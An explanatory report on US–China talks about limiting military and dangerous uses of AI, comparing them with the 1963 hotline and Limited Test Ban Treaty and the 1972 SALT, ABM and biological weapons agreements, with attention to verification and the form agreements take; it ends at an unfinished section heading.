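# US–China negotiation over AI weapons and dangerous uses of AI: what great-power agreements on new technology have achieved

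## What is being negotiated and what forms an agreement can take

Since 2023 the United States and China have held talks on limiting military and dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI). These talks are a form of arms control, in which rivals negotiate to ban, limit or reduce weapons or ways of using them. Great powers have reached arms control agreements on nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons, and the United States and China have made narrower deals with each other on military hotlines, commercial hacking and fentanyl. Some of these agreements took weeks to reach and others took most of a decade. They can help in judging whether the two governments could quickly ban a whole class of AI use, such as letting software decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon, and whether the ban would hold.

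As of early December 2026, the United States and China have published no binding ban. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. During that visit, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The most far-reaching claim came after Shenzhen, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither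 side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

### What the two sides might ban

Talk of banning dangerous AI can refer to at least four different things, and they differ in who would have to change their behaviour.

The narrowest subject under negotiation is AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 the two governments agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Such a rule stops a machine from giving the launch order, but it does not cover most of nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and systems a state uses to monitor, order and launch its weapons. Software could still search satellite data for signs of an attack, or rank the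 options for a president with minutes to choose. A leader who merely approves a machine's recommendation has less control than the 2024 statement implies.

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments dispute the exact definition, which would affect what an agreement covers. A broad definition could include the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, while a narrow one could exclude almost every weapon that anyone plans to build.

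In AI-run cyberattacks, a model finds weaknesses in a network and exploits them with little human direction. Soldiers, spies and criminals can all use the same tools, so an agreement limited to armed forces would cover only part of the problem. Bessent has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used for cyberattacks, and gave that as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead.

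The last candidate is misuse of powerful models by third parties, such as a terrorist group seeking help with a biological weapon. Neither government gains from such misuse, so it is probably the easiest subject to discuss. Xi told Trump in September that the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). According to Bessent's description in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the new dialogue should include exchanging methods for testing models. Companies and their regulators would do most of the work, with very little military involvement.

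Bessent's account of Shenzhen clearly covers nuclear use. Whether it covers autonomous weapons depends on what "major" means and how much a person must do to count as involved. An officer who approves the opening of a campaign has taken part in the decision, even if drones then pick every target.

### Bans, limits and confidence-building measures

A ban prohibits a weapon or a way of using one. A numerical limit caps how many weapons, such as missile launchers or warheads, a country may have. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as notification or regular talks, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without banning or limiting any weapons.

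*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that the steps of September 2026 belong in this last category. The dialogue and the incident channel would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and neither includes a means of verification or enforcement. The published texts appear to support this reading. If the two governments ever wrote down the promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen, it would go further, because it would ban a use of AI.

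Numerical limits suit objects that inspectors can count. With AI there is little to count except chips and data centres, and a ceiling on those would conflict with the two governments' competition over chips. A breach of a ban is easier to establish, because one confirmed case is enough, whereas under a ceiling of a thousand launchers somebody has to show that there are more than a thousand. But a ban requires each side to give up the whole capability and to believe that the other has done so too.

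### Five forms of agreement

Governments can record the same promise in several ways. From weakest to strongest, the usual forms are:

- Separate readouts: each government publishes its own account of a meeting, often within a day. Nobody signs anything and nothing binds either side in law. A readout does attach a leader's name to a sentence, and the other side can quote it back later.
- Joint statement: both governments issue one text. The commitment is still political, but officials have had to settle the same words in two languages, which can take days or months.
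- Memorandum of understanding: ministries or armed forces sign a document on procedure, for example who calls whom, on what line and how soon. Many memoranda carry only political weight. Some bind in law, because lawyers go by the wording and the intentions of the signatories and pay little attention to the title. Drafting usually takes months.
- Executive agreement: a US president makes a binding international agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote. It can take effect on signature, so the time it needs is the time the negotiators need. A later president can often drop it with as little ceremony.
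- Treaty: in American usage, an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present must approve before the president ratifies it. This takes months at best. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

Executive agreements and treaties bind the United States equally under international law, but they differ in domestic law and politics. A treaty can state a rule that US courts will enforce, as Justice Department lawyers explained in an opinion on arms control, and a Senate vote makes it politically harder for the next president to withdraw.

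The Shenzhen meeting showed the weakness of readouts. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control" but contains nothing about military decisions. The boldest commitment of the year therefore rests on a television interview with one side's finance minister. Selective accounts are normal. After the May summit, the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet, though the subject had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. The two sides' accounts differ even on the name of the new forum. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI since September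 and does not imply AI beyond human ability. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence".

At least one agreement of a more formal kind is in prospect, though on a related subject. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September China's Foreign Ministry said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, in a one-page statement with few details.

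An agreement's form is separate from its content. Governments can put a sweeping ban in a non-binding meeting summary or use a binding agreement to set up a telephone hotline. They can also act without a shared text, as in 1991, when George H. W. Bush and then Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or formal verification.

### Who can commit each country

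American law restricts how the United States can agree to binding limits on its armed forces. The restriction, section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the US Code, goes back to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §2573* reproduces the current wording, which bars any action under the same chapter of the Code "or any other Act" from obliging the United States to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation authorising the step.

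Almost every phrase in the section is open to argument. A readout or a joint statement creates no legal obligation, so a president can approve one freely. A binding promise that a human will always order a nuclear launch restricts a procedure and arguably does not limit armaments. A binding promise not to field autonomous weapons looks much more like a limit on armaments, and a significant one. Rules against misuse by third parties would apply to companies, so the section would not cover them, although a president would still need some other law to compel the companies. The section also refers to action under an "Act", so a president who relied on constitutional powers alone could claim that it does not apply. The courts have left much of the boundary between president and Congress in foreign affairs unsettled.

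A president can seek approval for an agreement through ordinary legislation in both houses of Congress instead of a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress used this route in 1972 for the first agreement limiting American and Soviet offensive missiles. The Justice Department lawyers concluded that Congress can authorise a president to change American obligations substantially, even those under an existing arms control treaty. Section 2573(b) has also been used in political arguments. When Barack Obama sought further nuclear cuts with Russia, The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, cited it to argue that he could not bypass the Senate.

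China's formal rules look similar. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. But Xi leads the Communist Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so his promises face no equivalent of a hostile Senate. Promises from lower-ranking officials are worth less. Before the September summit, Bessent discussed AI with He Lifeng, a vice premier who handles the economy, but neither has authority over nuclear forces.

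### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. For missiles, states first relied on "national technical means", which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring that need no access to the other's territory. Satellites could spot missile silos, which are large and take months to dig, and submarines, which have to come into port. Later agreements added on-site inspections, and the New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 each a year.

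Little of this carries over to AI. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from above as one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight, so an inspector who found the right code one day would know little about what the drone ran the next. Reading the code would also reveal how the weapon works and how to defeat it, which no military will readily allow, and the inspector would still have to trust that weapons in the field ran the same code. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. It is already hard to establish who carried out a cyber attack, and harder still to establish whether a person or a model chose the target.

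Computing capacity and publicly released models are easier to check. Chips and data centres are physical, and the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city, so outsiders can find them. Outsiders can then learn how much computing a country has, but very little about how the country uses it. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, the other government can test it directly for dangerous abilities, without inspectors or permission. Rules on third-party misuse are therefore somewhat easier to check than rules on weapons, at least for models that the public can obtain.

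Governments can reach an agreement even when compliance is hard to check, but the difficulty pushes them towards promises that they would keep anyway or that would do them limited harm if broken.

### From a summit to a rule

Officials usually negotiate the wording of an agreement in the weeks before a summit, and the leaders approve a sentence or two that their staffs have already cleared. In 2026 much of this preparation took place in trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations days before the September summit. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) says the two countries had already agreed at the May summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

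The approved sentence then goes to the bodies that can carry it out. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would have to write a promise about human control of weapons into orders, training and equipment design. Civilian regulators and AI companies would have to carry out a promise about testing powerful models. An incident channel needs a named office at each end, a list of what counts as an incident, and someone authorized to answer. Any of these bodies can delay, and a ministry that took no part in drafting the sentence has little reason to act quickly.

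A headline about a summit therefore reveals little about how fast a rule will follow or whether it will last. Five questions make it easier to compare one agreement with another:

1. What prompted it? A crisis, a threat of sanctions and a leader's wish for a successful visit give officials different reasons to finish the work.
2. How long did it take, including preparation? A deal that seems to appear in a weekend may rest on years of drafts and unofficial talks.
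3. Who settled the details: the leaders, diplomats, soldiers, scientists or regulators?
4. How did each side check that the other was complying, if it checked at all?
5. What happened when relations soured? Washington and Beijing quarrel regularly over chips, trade and Taiwan, and an agreement that works only in good months would be of little use in a crisis.

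## The 1963 hotline and test ban

In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements within seven weeks. On 20 June they signed a memorandum on the "hotline", a direct line between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August, together with Britain, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Scientists from both sides had started work on the subject five years before the final talks, which took about ten days. People who believe that rivals can ban a dangerous technology quickly often cite the treaty because those final talks were so short.

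### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

Public pressure for a ban grew after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the prediction. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals of May 1955. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, verification was the most persistent obstacle to a ban. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower in 1956 that no country could hide a nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower answered that only the largest tests were certain to be noticed. In 1958 Bulganin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to let scientists examine the question.

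They met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, summarises their conclusions. An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a pulse of radio energy and radioactive debris that drifts for thousands of kilometres, so a control system with enough listening posts could detect one as small as one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. Under the oceans, sound from even a small explosion carries up to 10,000 kilometres. A deep underground explosion traps its debris in the rock and sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too. Seismologists could tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground, since an explosion pushes outwards in every direction while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. In a small event, that first movement was too faint to read unless several stations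 were fairly close.

Underground tests therefore determined the size of the network. To monitor them down to one kiloton, the Western scientists wanted about 650 stations and the Soviet scientists proposed 100. Both sides then accepted a looser standard of five kilotons, for which the West wanted 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure, although it meant 15 to 20 posts on their own territory, each with 30 or more staff. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be earthquakes or bombs, so someone would have to visit the sites. The Soviet scientists also accepted the principle of site visits. Scoville concluded that Moscow had no intention of testing in secret and would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk getting caught.

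That forecast proved accurate. The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, and treaty negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October. After a final series of tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped for almost three years. Each had made its own public statement, with its own conditions, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer felt bound by the moratorium, though it would give notice before testing. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government said that it would resume testing. It did so two days later, and the United States followed within about two weeks. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year, according to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace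 Research Institute.

### The deadlock over inspections

Meanwhile the treaty negotiators were stuck on how many site visits each country would have to allow, and bad data made agreement harder. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that recent underground tests showed that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this claim to a US Air Force office that had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Soviets rightly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that several years passed before an American review found the error.

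The offers on annual inspections in each country moved roughly as follows:

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

By the spring of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were four inspections a year apart, and Kennedy was privately willing to go down to six or even five. They also disagreed about how large an area a team could search, who would serve on it and which events would justify a visit. They had even misunderstood each other's offers. Khrushchev thought an American ambassador had said that two to four inspections would be enough, but Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure the ambassador had mentioned was eight to ten.

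A Soviet fear of spying lay behind the dispute over the number of inspections, and it had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Each extra visit would therefore have put Moscow at a military disadvantage, whether or not it planned to cheat.

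The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager to reach an agreement. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, a test ban was a "far simpler question", and he renewed the offer of two or three inspections, which he had withdrawn a year earlier. But underground tests were still no easier to identify. Further talks in early 1963 failed on the same points as before, and the first result of the crisis was instead the hotline.

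### The hotline

The United States had proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union made a similar proposal that July, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament that it refused to split up. On 12 December, six weeks after the crisis, the United States suggested that the two sides adopt a link between their capitals as a separate measure. Six months later, their representatives at the Geneva disarmament conference, Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963).

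The line carried typed messages and had no telephone. Its main circuit was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup and let the operators coordinate. Each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters, so that Washington could write in English and Moscow in Russian. The Americans sold the Soviets encoding machines, and each side's embassy delivered the tapes that held the keys to the code. Under the annex, each country paid the rent for the stretch of cable nearest its own capital, and the two split the rent for the stretch between London and Helsinki.

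The hotline agreement was much easier to reach than a test ban because it limited no weapons and exposed no military sites. Each government could check that the other had kept its word by sending a message and waiting for the reply. The memorandum took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and left maintenance and operating instructions to agencies that the two governments would name. *Moscow Washington hot line up and running* (Realtime1960s, 1963) reports that the line was working by 26 August, just over two months after the signing.

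The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviets from misreading the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean, and the two countries used it again during the 1973 war. They agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The 1963 agreement requires each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require an answer. This limitation also matters for the military lines that the United States and China have set up since 1998.

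### Ten days in Moscow

Much of the work on the treaty was done before the delegations met. On 15 April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow with authority to speak for them (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Khrushchev agreed after further private letters. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington, and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Few people in the American government had known of either decision, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*.

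At that stage the declared aim was still a ban on all tests. Officials preparing for the Moscow talks doubted they would succeed, and several thought a partial ban would do little to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Then, in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground.

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat who had known Khrushchev for years, and Macmillan sent a minister, Lord Hailsham. On 15 July they met Khrushchev in the Kremlin for more than three hours. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by withdrawing the offer of two or three inspections. He would not allow even one, and compared Western inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman and Hailsham said they would have preferred a complete ban but would accept one that did not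 cover underground tests. The two sides had thus settled the main bargain on the first afternoon. Each side also brought a draft, and the Western one dated from August 1962.

Khrushchev left the rest to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who worked through the text with the two envoys. Khrushchev soon agreed to drop the Soviet draft's reference to France, which was absent from the talks. The Western draft allowed explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but the final text banned them in the three environments because outsiders could not easily tell them from weapons tests. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances but did not insist on it. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

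In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a test ban that the Soviet Union had rejected the previous August. Part of the reason was the Cuban crisis, and part was that both countries had just finished a large series of tests. Khrushchev told the envoys that there had been enough of them. China was probably just as important. Kennedy wanted a treaty that would put pressure on Beijing, which was close to testing its first bomb, and on 18 July Harriman wrote in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev's first concern was his "battle" with the Chinese communists. Both governments therefore stood to gain from isolating China, but Khrushchev showed no interest when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme.

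Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. The heads of the American armed forces had opposed a test ban for years, and their testimony could have defeated it. They supported the treaty on condition that the White House continue testing underground and improve American monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

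### A ban cut to fit what could be checked

The treaty has no inspectors or international control posts. The negotiators left out underground tests, and underground was the only environment in which the two sides disagreed about detection. In the other three, each side could rely on national technical means, such as aircraft and listening posts. The United States later extended its network, partly through a secret arrangement with Britain for new stations in Commonwealth countries. The US–Soviet missile agreements of 1972 relied on the same kind of monitoring.

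The idea of leaving underground tests out of a ban was several years old by 1963. In January 1959 John McCone, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and leaving underground ones until the two sides had solved verification. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the plan politically impossible, because the Soviets could break off the talks and blame Washington for retreating from a full ban. Three months later Eisenhower offered a similar ban, and the Soviets refused. The United States and Britain tried again in 1961 and 1962.

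The narrower ban also let the generals and weapons laboratories continue developing warheads through underground tests, the ability they most wanted to keep. This made the treaty easier to ratify but greatly reduced its effect on the arms race.

### What the treaty changed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 117 tests in the atmosphere or under water in 1962, four in 1963 and none afterwards, according to the Stockholm institute. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. After the treaty entered into force, radiation from fallout began to approach natural levels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

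Testing continued underground, where the three countries had exploded 93 devices by the end of 1962 and exploded about 1,200 more between 1964 and 1992. The United States tested more often under the treaty than it had before the moratorium, averaging about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with roughly 24 a year from 1951 to 1958.

Underground tests also leaked. The treaty prohibits underground tests that spread "radioactive debris" beyond the testing country's borders, but the negotiators never discussed what the phrase covered. Washington took it to mean particles and gases, while Moscow took it to mean only particles. American aircraft and stations picked up material from a Soviet test in January 1965, and in December 1970 an American test in Nevada sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and traces reached Canada. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban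 Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" by which both governments kept such incidents out of the news. Both could detect these possible breaches, but neither wanted to endanger the treaty by pursuing them publicly.

France and China refused to sign the treaty, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing. France carried out 46 atmospheric tests between 1966 and 1974, and China carried out 23 by 1980. The treaty therefore failed to stop the country Kennedy most wanted it to restrain. When American diplomats protested about a Chinese atmospheric test in 1976, a Chinese diplomat replied that the United States had no standing to complain because it had done the same.

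The three governments promised in the treaty's preamble to keep working for an end to all tests. No American administration made a serious attempt until Jimmy Carter's in the late 1970s, perhaps because the treaty had removed the fallout that had alarmed the public. A comprehensive treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that it had still not entered into force thirty years later.

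### How quick was it?

The Moscow talks on the test ban lasted ten days. The treaty was initialled a little over three months after Kennedy and Macmillan's letter of April 1963, five years after the Geneva experts first met, and eight years after the first Soviet proposal in 1955. Earlier talks had produced most of what the envoys needed in Moscow, including the science of detection, a draft text and a clear view of where the two sides could not agree. Khrushchev said at the first meeting that there was nothing new in the Western arguments about underground tests, and that further discussion would only repeat them.

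This count arguably exaggerates the difficulty. The experts had shown by August 1958 that outsiders could detect tests in the air and the oceans, and the Western powers offered an atmospheric ban the following April. If the Soviet Union had accepted, a narrow ban would have taken less than a year from the start of technical talks. Negotiators spent most of the remaining time trying to ban all tests and waiting until both leaders wanted the narrower agreement.

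Even that faster route began with seven weeks of joint scientific work on what each side could detect. To apply the same method to AI, the United States and China would need to find a dangerous use that leaves evidence outside the country responsible, as an atmospheric test does.

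## The 1972 missile, naval and biological weapons agreements

In less than seven weeks in the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on biological weapons, warships and nuclear missiles. On 10 April they joined Britain and dozens of other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. On 25 May the heads of the two navies signed rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. The next day President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The Soviet Union was soon violating the convention on a huge scale. The naval rules were far more modest, and the two navies were still meeting to review them in 2019. The missile agreements mostly held, but they did not limit the number of separately targeted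 warheads each missile could carry, and such warheads did the most to enlarge both arsenals.

### The private channel and the summit date

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, almost three years after President Lyndon Johnson first proposed them. Soviet leaders were reluctant at first to limit missile defences, and their invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 then delayed the talks further.

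The United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. A government that fears its missiles will not get through has a reason to build more, so a race in defences would probably speed up the race in missiles. The Soviet delegation wanted to start with a treaty on defences alone. The Americans, who had stopped adding missile silos while the Soviets were still digging them, wanted the same deal to limit offensive missiles.

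The official delegations, under Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, could not settle this. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, settled it in private meetings that most of the US government knew nothing about. Smith learned of the bargain only after Kissinger had made it. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced the terms, which combined a treaty on missile defences with "certain measures" on offensive missiles.

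The private channel let two people whom their leaders trusted agree on a trade that the delegations had failed to reach for a year, but it also excluded the specialists. Kissinger had left it unclear whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines, and American negotiators spent much of the next year trying to include them. In April 1972 Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow and came back with a ceiling of 950 Soviet submarine missiles, which Smith considered too high to restrain Soviet plans much.

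By then the talks had a deadline, because the two governments had announced in October 1971 that Nixon would visit Moscow the following May, and both leaders wanted something to sign. Two weeks before the visit Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using, but Brezhnev did not withdraw the invitation. During the summit Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, haggled over the size of silos and the replacement of old submarines, while the delegations in Helsinki finished the texts. Nixon and Brezhnev signed them late on 26 May.

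Some of the wording was loose. The freeze barred each side from replacing light missiles with "heavy" ones, but the delegations never agreed on what counted as heavy, so the Americans issued their own definition. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19 without breaking any rule it had accepted. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces many of the early compliance disputes to vague treaty language. The summit date only partly explains the lack of an agreed definition, because the Soviet side had resisted one well before the final week.

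### Limits that satellites could check

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could warn of an attack but could not track warheads over the interior and guide interceptors to them. The treaty also banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one area each.

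Neither side gave up much. As Podvig and Woolf point out, both had already concluded that missile defences were expensive and could do little. The US Senate had nearly cut off funding years before, and the Soviet Union had scaled back its programme in the late 1960s. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

The second text, the Interim Agreement, froze offensive missile launchers for five years at roughly these levels:

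| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (maximum) | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet figure for land-based launchers is an American estimate, because the agreement prohibited new construction without giving a number. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers because it left out bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, and because American missiles were about to carry far more warheads. Many senators still disliked the unequal figures, and when Congress approved the agreement, it asked for equal limits in any future treaty.

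Neither text allowed inspections. Each side relied on satellites and its other "national technical means", and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, as the State Department explained to Congress. A government that had once treated overhead photography as spying now had to tolerate it. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could not see spare missiles in a warehouse or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

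### How the two sides handled complaints

The treaty set up a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to deal with questions that arose later. Both delegations wanted one and agreed on the text of the article creating it early in the talks, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever technical advisers it chose. The commission could discuss suspected breaches, interference with satellites and possible amendments, but it had no power to punish anyone.

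The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that this secrecy made the exchanges "rather candid and direct" and was a large part of why the commission worked. By then it had completed 15 sessions, written the procedures for dismantling surplus launchers and negotiated a protocol to speed up emergency messages under a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Much of the work was extremely detailed. When the Americans complained in the mid-1970s that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be taking part in ABM tests, the activity soon stopped, and the commission later agreed on several paragraphs defining "tested in an ABM mode".

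The hardest case was a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building it far from the country's periphery, which broke the treaty. The United States raised the issue in the commission in 1983, and the Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also suggested a reading of "periphery" that would have included the site.

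Podvig and Woolf conclude that Soviet planners put the radar there for convenience, and that it could not have guided interceptors effectively. The breach therefore did little military harm, but it raised doubts about Soviet compliance with other agreements. It was also useful to Ronald Reagan's administration, which had just announced a plan for a nationwide missile defence that the treaty did not permit. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985 while accusations of Soviet cheating circulated in the press. American delegates to the treaty's 1988 review had orders to press for the radar's removal but to "refrain from entering into negotiations" about compliance, according to the Reagan Library's *ABM Treaty Review Instructions*.

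Mikhail Gorbachev's government ended the dispute in 1989 by admitting the violation and agreeing to dismantle the radar. The commission's experts had met regularly for six years and had the facts available, but the dispute ended only when the Soviet leadership changed its policy. Podvig and Woolf draw a similar conclusion from later disputes, that technical bodies can find a solution when both governments want one but can do little otherwise.

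The treaty lasted until George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave it. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes.

### The warheads that nobody limited

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile hit several targets. After the main rockets burn out, a small steerable stage turns and releases the warheads one at a time, each on its own path. The United States first tested the technique in August 1968, partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In theory, MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting, because one missile could destroy several of the other side's missiles in their silos.

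A ban on MIRV flight tests would have been fairly easy to check. Radars and ships could track the warheads as they separated, and no military would depend on such a complicated system without testing it many times. But by the spring of 1970 the Americans had been testing MIRVs for well over a year, and the Soviets had not tested a true one.

The two delegations' proposals in Vienna that spring reflected this gap. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment if inspectors could visit missile sites. This ban would have let it keep a design that already worked while preventing Soviet engineers from finishing theirs, and American officials had every reason to expect Moscow to refuse the inspectors. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests, with no inspections. Its engineers could then have caught up, and nobody outside could have known what the factories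 were making. Neither delegation tried hard to reach a compromise, and the talks moved on to other subjects.

In June 1970, about two months after the exchange began, the US Air Force deployed its first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each. The navy followed in 1971 with the Poseidon, which usually carried about ten. The ABM Treaty then removed the main public argument for MIRVs by leaving almost no defences to overwhelm, but neither government reconsidered. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from the middle of the decade on larger missiles that could carry heavier loads. In 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." The United States had about 1,700 long-range missiles throughout the 1970s, and by the end of the decade they carried some 7,000 warheads.

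Negotiators eventually found a rule that each side could check with satellites and radars. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, if either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. By then thousands of the warheads were in place, and the treaty never entered into force. A simple ban would have been more feasible before August 1968, when neither side had anything to give up and a single flight test would have exposed a breach. Countries may likewise have nothing to give up for some uses of AI that no military has adopted yet. But a test is less likely to expose a breach, because engineers can test software inside a building.

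### Rules for warships and aircraft

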